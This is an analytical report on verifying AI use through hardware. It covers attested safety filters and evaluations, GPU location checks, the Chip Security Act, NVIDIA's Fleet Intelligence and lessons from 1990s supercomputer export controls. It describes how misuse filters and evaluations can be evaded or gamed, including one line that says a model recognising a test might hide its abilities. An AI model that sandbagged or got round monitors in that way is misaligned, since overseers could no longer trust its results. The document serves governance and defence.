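Under this proposal, every prompt passes through safety classifiers inside the TEE. A flagged conversation goes to a second private AI system, which decides what to do under its own published rules. The software also records the computing resources each request uses and regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident log. Auditors examine the software that carries out these rules but never read the conversations.

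Parts of this already exist. Anderson and colleagues report that Google checks each answer inside a protected environment for policy violations and copyrighted material. Meta's log has entries for "integrity rules" and an "integrity database", which suggests Meta also screens for abuse. Meta hides the amount of traffic between its main service and any classifiers so its staff can't infer the results.

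Besides blocking answers, a misuse team also notices when someone keeps trying or spreads a hacking project over fifty harmless-looking requests. Meta's service receives each request without the sender's identity, handles it independently, and keeps nothing afterwards. Apple and Google also promise to discard data when the work is done. These promises hamper monitoring more than encryption does, because even a perfect classifier inside the TEE could examine only one conversation at a time. Anonymous credentials make it possible to limit how often someone uses the service, which slows an attacker down. But to detect patterns, the service would have to keep some history for each user inside the protected environment, which would require the companies to weaken their promises.

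A hash in a public log shows that everyone gets the same filter and when it changes, but not what the filter looks for. A classifier that flags bomb-making and one that flags criticism of a government are both files of numbers, which are hard to tell apart by reading them. Publishing the classifier would let researchers test it, but attackers could then practise on their own copies until they found wording that got through. Meta releases its code to researchers but keeps its models private. Independent auditors could test a filter with secret examples without publishing the filter, using the method described at the end of this section.

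Operators will want to fix a filter the same day they learn of a new way around it. Meta's system allows this because they only have to register the new version's hash in the log before using it. Withdrawing the old version takes longer. Meta publishes a new revocation list every three hours, but each list remains valid for 24 hours, so a server could keep presenting an outdated one for most of a day. Outside researchers may also see an update only after it is in use. When software contains a security fix that its maker has not yet announced, Meta may wait about 90 days before releasing the software to them. The log therefore helps people discover a bad filter after it has been put into use, but doesn't ensure that anyone approved it first.

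When dangerous conversations are rare, human review can expose many innocent ones. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day, 100 of them dangerous. A filter that caught all 100 and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would send reviewers about 10,000 innocent conversations every day, or 100 for each dangerous one. The second AI system could reduce that number, but it would also make mistakes.

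| Response to a flagged conversation | Who reads it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | Nobody | The user can rephrase and try again |
| Let a second AI decide whether to suspend access | Nobody, unless the user appeals | Mistakes go uncorrected if users don't appeal; requires a way to suspend an anonymous user |
| Send an excerpt to human reviewers under a published rule | Reviewers | The operator can no longer promise that nobody will read messages |

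Appeals are practical because users can choose to reveal their own messages. WhatsApp already lets users export a report with their requests, the answers and the attestation evidence. Meta created these reports so that users and researchers could audit the service, and someone who had lost access unfairly could also show one to a reviewer.

For most services, letting a second AI suspend users, with a right of appeal, is probably the best compromise. For a model that could give real help with a biological weapon, a narrow rule that sends a few cases to human reviewers is easier to justify, because missing one attacker could lead to many deaths. In that case, the operator should tell users exactly what the rule covers, and attestation can prove that the software follows it.

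Attested monitoring covers only the copies of the model that run the monitoring software. Gloria Z points out that the owner of the machine could start a second confidential virtual machine without filters, and the first could not detect it. This matters more for a government that suspects the company than for a company that wants to stop its customers from misusing a model.

### Whether the hardware itself can be audited

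Reproducible builds can show whether a program matches its source code, but not whether a chip works as its maker says. Gloria Z therefore calls hardware auditability the biggest problem for using TEEs to govern AI.

An attestation report is only as reliable as the chip that produces it, and customers can't inspect the chip's full design, supply chain or manufacture. A government could send an auditor into the factory, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor. Even if the chip were perfect, customers would still have to trust whoever controls the keys, because anyone who can certify a false key can forge a report for any software without having a real chip.

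Gloria Z considers some of this solvable. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra are further along than many people realise, and mainly need effort and industry support. Software bugs and known side channels can be dealt with through years of testing. It is still unsettled who should create and certify the keys, and how to account for all the computing that a data centre does.

This ranking makes sense for an agreement between rival governments, where a chip maker's own government might order it to forge reports. Meta puts collusion with its hardware suppliers outside its threat model, which is reasonable for a messaging company but perhaps not for a dissident whose government has power over the supplier. For most private services, software is the more urgent concern. The worst problems at WhatsApp were mistakes that one skilled insider could have exploited, and fixing them didn't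 require new chips. Apple's requirement for two independent roots of trust also helps with the key problem, because one dishonest manufacturer could no longer forge a report alone.

### Running secret tests on secret weights

A regulator or safety institute may want to know whether a model can help make a weapon. The lab doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the evaluator doesn't want to hand over its questions, because the lab could train the model to do well on them. A TEE can bring the two together so that only the result comes out. This is called an attested evaluation. The parts described so far suggest how one could work:

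1. The lab and the evaluator agree on a program that loads a model, asks it questions, grades the answers and outputs a score. Each reads the source code and builds the program to check its hash.
2. The program starts in a confidential virtual machine with a GPU, and both parties check the attestation reports.
3. The lab releases the key to its weights, and the evaluator releases the key to its questions.
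4. The program hashes the weights and the questions as they load, then runs the test.
5. It publishes a signed statement containing the score, both hashes and its own attestation report.
6. The virtual machine shuts down and its memory keys disappear.

A test with 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, so the score carries only about ten bits of information, far too little to reconstruct the model's weights. The lab also learns almost nothing about the questions from a single run. But if it could submit hundreds of slightly different models, it could keep the changes that raised the score and gradually tune its model to the test. The evaluator should therefore limit the number of attempts.

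The statement could also link the test to the service people use. Meta's log already has a place for the hash of the language model. If that hash matched one in an evaluator's statement, a phone could confirm that it was connected to the model that passed the test. The statement should also identify the system prompt, filters and tools, because a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to how a service behaves with different ones.

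The hash has to be unambiguous. Trail of Bits found that Meta's hashes of private files did not preserve the files' structure, which it rated a low-severity problem. For example, if a program joins two files containing "12" and "3" and hashes "123", it gets the same result as for files containing "1" and "23". A lab could exploit a similar weakness to create two models with the same hash and submit only the safer one. Gloria Z also warns against hashing too early, because if the software converts the weights to a less precise format after recording the hash, the model that answers questions differs from the one on record.

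Published trials provide only limited evidence so far. According to Gloria Z, TEE-based verification had produced promising results with a small model inside a CPU enclave, but nobody had yet shown that the methods work for frontier models or in production. Based on Asad and Grunseid's measurements, the extra computing would probably be manageable for a model that fits on one GPU server, although a multiple-choice test, in which the model mostly reads, would slow down more than an ordinary chat. Checking the program and making its build reproducible may take more work than running the test.

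Automated scoring also limits what the evaluator can learn. Expert testers read a model's answers and change their approach as they go, which they can't do if they see only a final score. The evaluator could let them read the answers, but the lab would then need to check the answers for secrets. A second model inside the TEE would have to grade any written answers, and its mistakes would affect the score. A model that recognises the test might hide its abilities, and attestation would still certify the misleading result.

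Finally, the lab should not supply the only machine, because the lab has a reason to want a good score, and someone with physical access to a server can forge the CPU's part of the evidence. Running the test on hardware that a neutral party controls would reduce this risk, and the TEE would still help keep the weights and questions secret from that party's staff.

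## Verifying where chips are and what they are used for

NVIDIA gives each GPU its own signing key so that customers can verify the chip is genuine before sending it secrets. A government can use the same key to check where the chip is and, with additional hardware, what it is computing.

The most immediate use of verification is export control. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced accelerators to China, but it cannot reliably track a chip after a legal sale to another country. Smugglers usually import GPUs legally through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them to China, as researcher Erich Grunewald explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Some shipments contain 10,000 GPUs. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers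 with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

An international agreement to limit dangerous AI training would face the same difficulty, because inspectors can't check what a chip is doing if they don't know where it is.

### Locating a chip by the delay in its answers

GPS is poorly suited to verifying where chips are because its signals are too weak to reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, describes delay-based checks as the most promising approach.

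Suppose a cloud company says a GPU is in Kuala Lumpur. To check this, inspectors use a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location in the same city.

1. The landmark server sends the GPU a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The GPU signs the nonce with its attestation key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificates.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so a round trip of t milliseconds means that the distance d to the chip satisfies

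d ≤ 200 × t/2 = 100t kilometres

Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there can't respond in under 25 milliseconds. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 1,900 kilometres away, so the minimum response time from there is 19 milliseconds.

| Fastest answer | Greatest possible distance | What an inspector can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 3 milliseconds | 300 km | The chip is in western Malaysia or close to it |
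| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | The chip is not in China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | The chip may be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection |

Indirect cable routes, router delays and the time the chip takes to sign its response all loosen the bound on its distance, by 100 kilometres for every extra millisecond. An honest operator may therefore look suspicious, but a smuggler can't use a slow connection to make a distant chip seem near. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest response removes some of the extra distance.

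The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within 1.4 milliseconds to show that it isn't in China, and signing the answer could take longer than that. Inspectors should also allow for radio links, because signals travel about 50% faster through air than through glass. This gives a more cautious bound of 150t kilometres, where t is the round-trip time in milliseconds. Under that bound, a chip in Shenzhen could answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in about 17 milliseconds.

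Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that operators can route location pings through proxy networks. That would fool a check based on internet addresses, but not one that times the GPU's signed response to a nonce. A proxy in Kuala Lumpur doesn't have the key of a GPU in Shenzhen, so it would have to forward the nonce there and wait for the reply, which adds delay.

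A stolen identity key defeats the location check, because an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign the nonces while the GPU worked in China. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from server CPUs but have not publicly shown they can extract one from an NVIDIA GPU, so the check should rely on the GPU's own key.

A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. Inspectors would notice that it had stopped responding, but they wouldn't know where it had gone, and they would have to rule out a power cut or a repair. A chip in a crate can't respond either. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that delay checks reveal little during shipping and warehousing.

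Regular pings also conflict with the strictest protection for model weights. The draft SL5 standard calls for an air-gapped network, and a GPU on such a network can't answer a landmark server outside it. Inspectors would have to visit the site or put their own server inside it.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make some form of location or inventory check a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. As of 5 December 2026, it was close to becoming law. A House committee backed it 42 to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

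On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defence package, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

People familiar with the negotiations told The Business Times that the bill had changed very little, so an earlier text should be a good guide. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June, gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. Commerce can choose among several kinds:

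- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for every chip and still controls them
- ping checks against a trusted landmark server
- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

The second option, which the text calls an attestation, is a statement from the company rather than a signed report from a chip, so a cloud company might comply without installing any location software. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by Huizenga's office, was stricter and required location verification for every covered chip within 180 days.

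The June text also lets Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Companies may have to report when a check fails, including when they find signs of tampering or spoofing. This partly addresses a criticism in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which pointed out that an earlier draft didn't say what would happen if someone compromised a TEE or faked the signals. Commerce would still have to work out the technical details.

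After two years, Commerce would begin annual reviews and could later require stronger mechanisms. It could also waive the rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if existing export powers could not adequately address competition from foreign chips that the rules didn't cover.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has already built a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could meet these requirements. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use the tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

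The customer installs an open-source program that reads data about the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service, but the program cannot change the GPUs' settings. It runs on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems but provides cryptographic attestation only on the two newer generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The data include power use, temperature and network delay, and the system signs them using a certificate built into each chip, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that an NVIDIA official said in 2025 that the location feature would estimate where chips are from the network delay to NVIDIA's servers.

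The reliability of the location check depends on which computer measures the delay. If NVIDIA's server times a signed answer from the GPU, the customer can only make the chip look farther away. If the customer's host machine measures the delay and the GPU only signs the result, a dishonest customer could supply a falsely short delay. NVIDIA has not said precisely how it will verify locations during government audits, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the tool would resist a smuggler who controls the host.

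The company also hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The figure of 100,000 GPUs shows that the software works on a large scale with cooperative customers, but catching uncooperative ones is much harder.

### Whether checking locations is practical and affordable

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Act. It called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor of the Act, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. NVIDIA didn't confirm this, and Foster said the representatives never put it in writing.

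The association's claim that location checks may be unworkable now looks weak. Researchers had demonstrated the method on H100 GPUs by 2025, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Google's parent company reportedly uses a similar method to track its own TPUs (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). The association's claim that the requirements are untested is stronger, since no published trial has tested a location check against smugglers trying to defeat it.

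The cost seems modest. Transformer cites IAPS estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. For comparison, the Financial Times found that smugglers had moved $1 billion of NVIDIA chips to China in three months.

In a September 2026 study, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that ping checks were more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommended adding a small number of inspections. Pings can cover every connected chip each day, while inspectors can find out why a chip has stopped responding or whether another device is answering for it. A smuggler who expected only pings could concentrate on stealing keys, but would also have to fake the hardware if an inspector might arrive.

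AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) argues that a location check that catches only some smugglers can still deter others. Shell companies currently disappear after a shipment. With daily checks, 10,000 smuggled GPUs would all stop responding at once, and investigators could trace the sale while the evidence was recent.

### What a location leaves out

A GPU in Singapore may be serving a local bank or training a model for a Chinese company that rents it over the internet. This is the more serious part of Hoefer's argument against the Act. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes renting as a growing way around the export rules. The US Commerce Department began restricting such access in November 2026, and Congress is considering a separate bill to give the department clear authority to do so. Enforcing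 the restrictions on renting depends on cloud companies knowing their customers, because a ping gives the same result whoever is using the chip.

Researchers can sometimes learn which chips trained a model by examining its weights. Before training begins, software sets the weights to random numbers, dividing the work among the GPU's processing units. Hopper has 132 of these units, and the main versions of Blackwell have 148 or 152. The number of units affects the pattern of random values, and traces of that pattern survive training.

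UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, repeated the process on different GPUs and found patterns that matched DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 and other Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using…*. When the group changed the number of units, the match disappeared. This is good evidence that the developers used Blackwell chips, but it doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. The test works only on models with public weights, and a developer who knows about it could evade it by generating the starting values on another kind of chip.

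### Building rules about use into the hardware

To verify a limit on training, inspectors would need evidence of what chips compute as well as where they are. Researchers have proposed several hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip to support such a limit.

The simplest method is metering, in which each chip counts its operations and signs the total. Suppose two governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A single GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take nearly 8,000 years to reach that limit, while a cluster of 100,000 would take 29 days. If the meters show that a company's chips performed only 10²⁵ operations in total in a year, the company can't have broken the limit that year on those chips.

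A high total is much harder to interpret, because answering users' questions also takes many operations. Inspectors would need to know which chips had worked together and on what. GPUs already have performance counters, and Fleet Intelligence collects data on power use, but both are meant for the operator. A meter that the chip's owner can't reset or bypass exists only in designs.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that accelerators could verify the configuration of their cluster and limit how many chips can connect. Such a limit could restrict large training runs, which need thousands of GPUs to exchange updates constantly, while still allowing a much smaller group to serve a model to users.

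For example, a group of 72 GPUs might have fast links between them but an outside connection limited to one gigabit per second. The updates for a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up two terabytes. Sending them to another group once would take almost four and a half hours, but an ordinary training run exchanges updates after every step. The same connection could carry about 30 million tokens of text per second, which is plenty for serving users. Training methods that exchange updates less often would make the limit less effective, so a regulator would have to revise it as those methods improved.

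NVIDIA's B300 servers can already divide GPUs into groups, but software on the host sets the routes, so the operator can change them. A limit that the operator could not bypass would need its settings locked inside the chips and would also have to cover the ordinary network cards that connect servers.

An operating licence is a signed permit, and a chip would run at full speed only while its licence was valid. The licensing authority might issue a licence for 90 days, or for a fixed number of operations if the owner could tamper with the chip's clock. To get another, the owner would have to show that the chip was still in an approved place. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a chip to verify its licence before connecting. NVIDIA's GPUs already check firmware signatures at start-up, which is part of the technology that operating licences need.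 But they don't check any government licence, and the June text of the Chip Security Act wouldn't require them to.

An embedded off-switch stops a chip when someone with the right key sends a signed command. An operating licence can have the same effect more slowly, because if the authority refuses to renew it, the chip runs only until the current licence expires. Operators can already cut a server's power, so the switch would matter mainly when the operator refused to act or had lost control of the machine. NVIDIA says its chips contain no such switch.

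The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed the most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would place a second processor beside the accelerator to monitor its work and block anything that broke the agreed rules. A tamper-responsive enclosure would surround both. The rules would be software, so the parties to an agreement could update them as AI changed. For example, two governments might start with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and later lower it. The second processor would accept the new rule only if both governments had signed it.

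This design would solve the problem that a fixed limit built into silicon in 2027 could be useless or harmful by 2030. But it would be difficult to engineer, because the second processor has to recognise prohibited training from the accelerator's activity, even when the owner tries to disguise it, and the enclosure has to resist an owner who has years to practise breaking in. The enclosure would also have to release more than a kilowatt of heat from a modern GPU, far more than the sealed IBM 4758 produced.

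| Mechanism | What exists | What is only designed |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Signing keys in GPUs, a demonstration on H100s, Fleet Intelligence | A system proven against owners who resist it |
| Metering | Performance counters that the operator controls | Signed totals that the owner can't falsify |
| Limits on linking chips | Groups of GPUs that software on the host controls | Limits that the owner can't change |
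| Operating licences | Signature checks on firmware | Chips that need a current permit to run |
| Off-switches | Ordinary power controls, in the operator's hands | A switch inside the chip that works without the operator |
| Flexible guarantees | Separate security processors and small sealed devices | A sealed accelerator with rules that several parties control |

Attested evaluations could support an agreement too, by showing that a model passed a test without revealing its weights.

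### The dispute over kill switches and back doors

NVIDIA opposes any hidden control over its chips, whether a back door, which bypasses a system's normal protections, or a kill switch, which lets an outsider disable the chip. In 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*. Reber argues that an attacker can find and use either one. Hospitals, banks and power companies may run the same model of GPU, so an attacker with one stolen key could shut down machines at all of them.

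Reber also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip from the 1990s that gave the US government a way to decrypt users' calls. Researchers found flaws in it, and customers didn't want a product whose keys the government held. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in this argument, since foreign customers who suspect American control of its chips may buy elsewhere.

China's government already has such suspicions. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained back doors. NVIDIA denied that it did. A Chinese customer has no easy way to confirm this, and even if it is true, a later firmware update made under a US government order could add a back door.

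Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it doesn't need a back door. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, states that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. The June text says only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, or a geofencing mechanism that would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. This isn't an outright ban. The same text has Commerce study methods to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, which might include ways to disable them.

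The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that attackers could use even a location mechanism to find or disable chips belonging to the US military or critical infrastructure. The bill's June text reduces this risk by exempting chips in the United States and not requiring hardware changes. But if NVIDIA used the same firmware everywhere, a flaw in it could still affect American customers.

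The danger depends largely on what the mechanism can do. Someone who broke into a landmark server could learn where many GPUs were, which is a serious leak, but could not stop the chips, because the server would only send nonces and check signatures. Someone who stole a licensing authority's key could approve smuggled chips, and someone who took the authority offline could eventually stop legitimate ones. Someone who stole the key to an off-switch could stop legitimate chips immediately. NVIDIA's argument is therefore strong against off-switches, weaker against licences that allow months for recovery, and weakest against a location check that users can inspect.

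NVIDIA has made the Fleet Intelligence program on the server open source, which helps reduce the remaining suspicion because customers can see what it collects. They still can't inspect all the firmware beneath it, and the data go to a service that NVIDIA runs. Power readings might also reveal when a lab is training a large model, so a customer worried about confidentiality should ask how long NVIDIA keeps the readings.

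A treaty between rival governments needs stronger verification than an American company's assurance. The flexHEG proposal calls for open designs and rules that no single government can change, but each side would still have to confirm that the factory had followed the design. Inspectors could partly avoid this problem by attaching their own monitoring devices or interviewing staff. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, finds that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware. Others would require large investments in new equipment, which governments would have to start building well before they needed it.

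## Judging what earlier processors and supercomputers can teach

Most hardware for verifying an AI agreement exists only as a design, so people argue about it by comparing it with older machines. Supporters point out that an iPhone already refuses to run unauthorised apps. Sceptics recall that the United States spent years trying to supervise exported supercomputers and had little to show for it. A comparison is useful only if the older machine faced a similar problem. Five questions help to check that:

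1. Is the attacker the same? Someone who wants free video games has less money and patience than an intelligence agency.
2. Does the attacker hold the machine? An owner can open it, freeze it or practise on a spare.
3. Is the prize as valuable? People spend more effort on a secret that is worth more.
4. Is the protected unit one chip or thousands? A method that works on a single chip may be too slow to repeat.
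5. Can the maker replace a broken design in time? Some flaws need only an update, while others last as long as the chip.

For AI accelerators, the answers depend on what the protection is for.

| Question | Hiding a lab's weights from a cloud company | Checking a government's promise about its own chips |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A dishonest administrator, or a spy who bribes one | The government that made the promise |
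| Who holds the machine | The cloud company, whose guards limit what one employee can do | The attacker, for years |
| Prize | A model that cost a fortune to train | The freedom to train a forbidden model |
| Protected unit | Every server with a copy of the weights | Thousands of chips that work together |
| Replacement | The lab can move to other servers | Inspectors need the owner's cooperation |

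A thief needs only one insecure server to copy a model's weights, but a government that wants to train a model secretly has to defeat the checks on thousands of chips. If breaking each chip took a week of laboratory work, the weights would be exposed, but a limit on training might still hold.

### Supercomputers under licence

Supercomputers can help a government develop nuclear weapons without test explosions, so the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 on safeguards for exporting them. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that the system worked until the mid-to-late 1980s. The machines were large, and manufacturers made few of them. Buyers also relied on the manufacturer's long-term support, so anyone who obtained a machine secretly would have struggled to keep it running.

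By the 1990s, the US Commerce Department could attach up to 36 conditions to an export licence. One required daily inspection of the computer's usage logs, with records kept for at least a year, and another required an independent consultant to audit the buyer every quarter. These conditions went further than a location check because they covered what the computer was doing.

Enforcement was much weaker. Commerce officials told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, that they might once have reviewed computer logs but no longer did (*Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls*, 1998). They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They left the checking to exporters, who had little reason to look for violations by their own customers.

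Commerce visited some buyers after delivery, in what it called post-shipment verification. GAO found that these visits showed only that the computer was present. Experts at the US nuclear weapons laboratories said an owner could easily hide what a computer was doing. An inspector could learn more by examining the data inside it, but that was expensive and intrusive, and the officials who made the visits had no computer training.

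China refused such visits until June 1998, and the conditions it then set made them nearly useless. It treated American requests as non-binding and insisted that a Chinese ministry carry out any check. American officials could attend only by invitation, and nobody could check a machine more than six months after it arrived.

US law required a check on every computer above a certain speed exported to China. Between 1996 and September 1998, American companies exported, or gave notice that they would export, about 580 such machines to China without individual licences. By 12 November 1998, the Commerce Department had completed one check under the new agreement, and another was pending. The agreement did not cover earlier exports or any machines sold to civilian buyers without a licence.

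One case shows how buyers evaded the paperwork. In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese scientific institute. Before delivery, the computer was resold to a second institute in Changsha, supposedly for teaching and research. American officials grew suspicious, and China's trade ministry eventually told them that the second institute did not exist. The real buyer was a company with military ties. Sun got the computer back in November 1997.

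This case closely matches export controls on AI chips on the first two questions, because a state or its front companies want the hardware and hold it after delivery. Technology has improved checks on a machine's presence, since a landmark server can challenge thousands of GPUs every day without an invitation. Checks on use have improved much less, because a GPU's signed answer doesn't show what it is computing. A government that relies on pings alone will therefore repeat the inspectors' main failure.

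### Safeguards that engineers proposed in the 1990s

Some of today's proposals are more than thirty years old. In 1994, American developers were working on four technical safeguards for exported computers.

| Safeguard | How it would have worked | Closest idea for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled-execution Unix | The operating system runs only approved programs | Chips that accept only signed code |
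| "Black box" recorder | A sealed device keeps a permanent record of activity | A meter that signs its totals |
| "Meltdown" software | The computer stops unless its maker updates it at fixed times | Operating licences |
| Automated auditing | Software searches activity logs for suspicious work | A second processor that recognises forbidden training |

The developers expected to begin testing within two years. Nobody had shown that the safeguards would be cheap, catch most illegal use, or resist a determined buyer, and officials doubted that computer makers would adopt them widely. The same doubts apply to the ideas in the right-hand column. Modern chips have one advantage in that they can sign a record with a key that the owner should be unable to extract, while the reliability of an ordinary log from the 1990s depended on the honesty of the person who kept it.

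In 1996, RAND also studied a tag that would combine satellite positioning, encryption and a radio link to report where a machine was, and perhaps what it was doing. For example, a tagged machine tool could report that it had made parts resembling aircraft components. RAND warned that buyers would choose untagged products unless every seller took part, and that tags should never be the only form of oversight.

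In a later GAO study, *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), officials and computer companies raised further problems. Tagging required the buyer's cooperation and might drive away honest customers who cared about privacy. Remote monitoring could not distinguish one application from another, and an unsupervised owner might tamper with the device unnoticed.

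The attestation keys in GPUs weaken some of these objections. A GPU needs no separate tag that someone could unscrew, and it can answer a ping without revealing its workload. But RAND's point about sellers still holds. If American chips report their location and a rival's do not, some buyers will prefer the rival's, even if they have nothing to hide.

### How cheap parallel machines overtook a speed limit

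The US government used MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, to decide which computers needed a licence. The figure was calculated from a computer's design and did not measure how fast it ran a particular program. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government had to keep raising its limits.

| Date | MTOPS | What the figure governed |
|---|---|---|
| Before autumn 1993 | 195 | The US definition of a supercomputer |
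| After autumn 1993 | 2,000 | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Licences for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Licences for all buyers in those countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same, up from 85,000 |

The last two figures come from GAO's 2000 study and from its *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002). Between January 1996 and January 2002, the limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months.

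Raising the limits also did not stop people from connecting many slow computers to make a fast one. In April 1998, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent four days and $150,000 building Avalon, a machine with 70 ordinary processors that reached 37,905 MTOPS. That averages about 540 MTOPS per processor. A civilian buyer in China then needed a licence only above 7,000 MTOPS, so a rule applied to each computer separately would not have restricted any of Avalon's parts.

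By 2000, such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they could not stop a country from linking uncontrolled machines.

Clusters were still inferior to purpose-built supercomputers. A carefully written program could reach 80–90% of a Cray supercomputer's top speed, but typically only 10–20% of a parallel machine's, because processors waited for data from one another. Some problems could not be divided among processors. Los Alamos officials told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. The controls therefore still caused some difficulty, although they no longer denied anyone the computing power they were supposed to restrict.

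The government had also loosened the controls before it had good evidence that they were failing. It relied heavily on a 1995 Stanford University study's conclusion that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, but GAO found no data to support this. In 1998 GAO reported that restricted countries could not readily buy comparable machines from foreign suppliers without restrictions, and that agencies had no evidence of buyers secretly upgrading American ones. Two years later GAO itself called the system ineffective, so a defensible control on computing can apparently become obsolete in about two years.

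Lewis argues in *H200* that buyers got around the MTOPS limits by combining weaker chips, that the government had to revise the limits constantly, and that the restrictions encouraged China to build its own chip industry. Lewis expects controls on AI chips, including NVIDIA's, to have the same result, and adds cases such as satellites and drones, where American restrictions helped foreign competitors. Because Lewis chose these failures to make a point and only briefly mentions a few successes, such as controls on designs for parts of military jet engines, the essay is good evidence that controls can backfire but doesn't show how often they do.

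The argument about combining chips is weaker for AI than it was for Avalon because AI requires far more of them. Anyone could buy Avalon's 70 processors without attracting attention. To match 100,000 modern accelerators with chips a tenth as fast, a developer would need a million chips, the electricity to run them and a network to connect them. A state could do this, but it would be expensive and hard to hide.

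GAO considered controls on the equipment that links computers, but the experts it consulted thought such controls nearly impossible because factories all over the world made cheap switches and cables. Training a large AI model requires much faster links, which fewer companies make. Limiting the links between accelerators may therefore be more practical than a similar rule would have been in 2000.

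AI limits need constant revision almost as much as MTOPS limits did, but they may have to fall rather than rise. MTOPS limits rose because ordinary computers caught up with them. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that developers need less hardware over time to build a model with a given dangerous ability. If the number of operations needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, and a fixed limit of 10²⁶ would no longer catch it.

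### What Intel SGX promised

Intel's SGX, introduced in 2015, protects a single program in an isolated region of memory called an enclave, so a remote party only has to check one expected hash.

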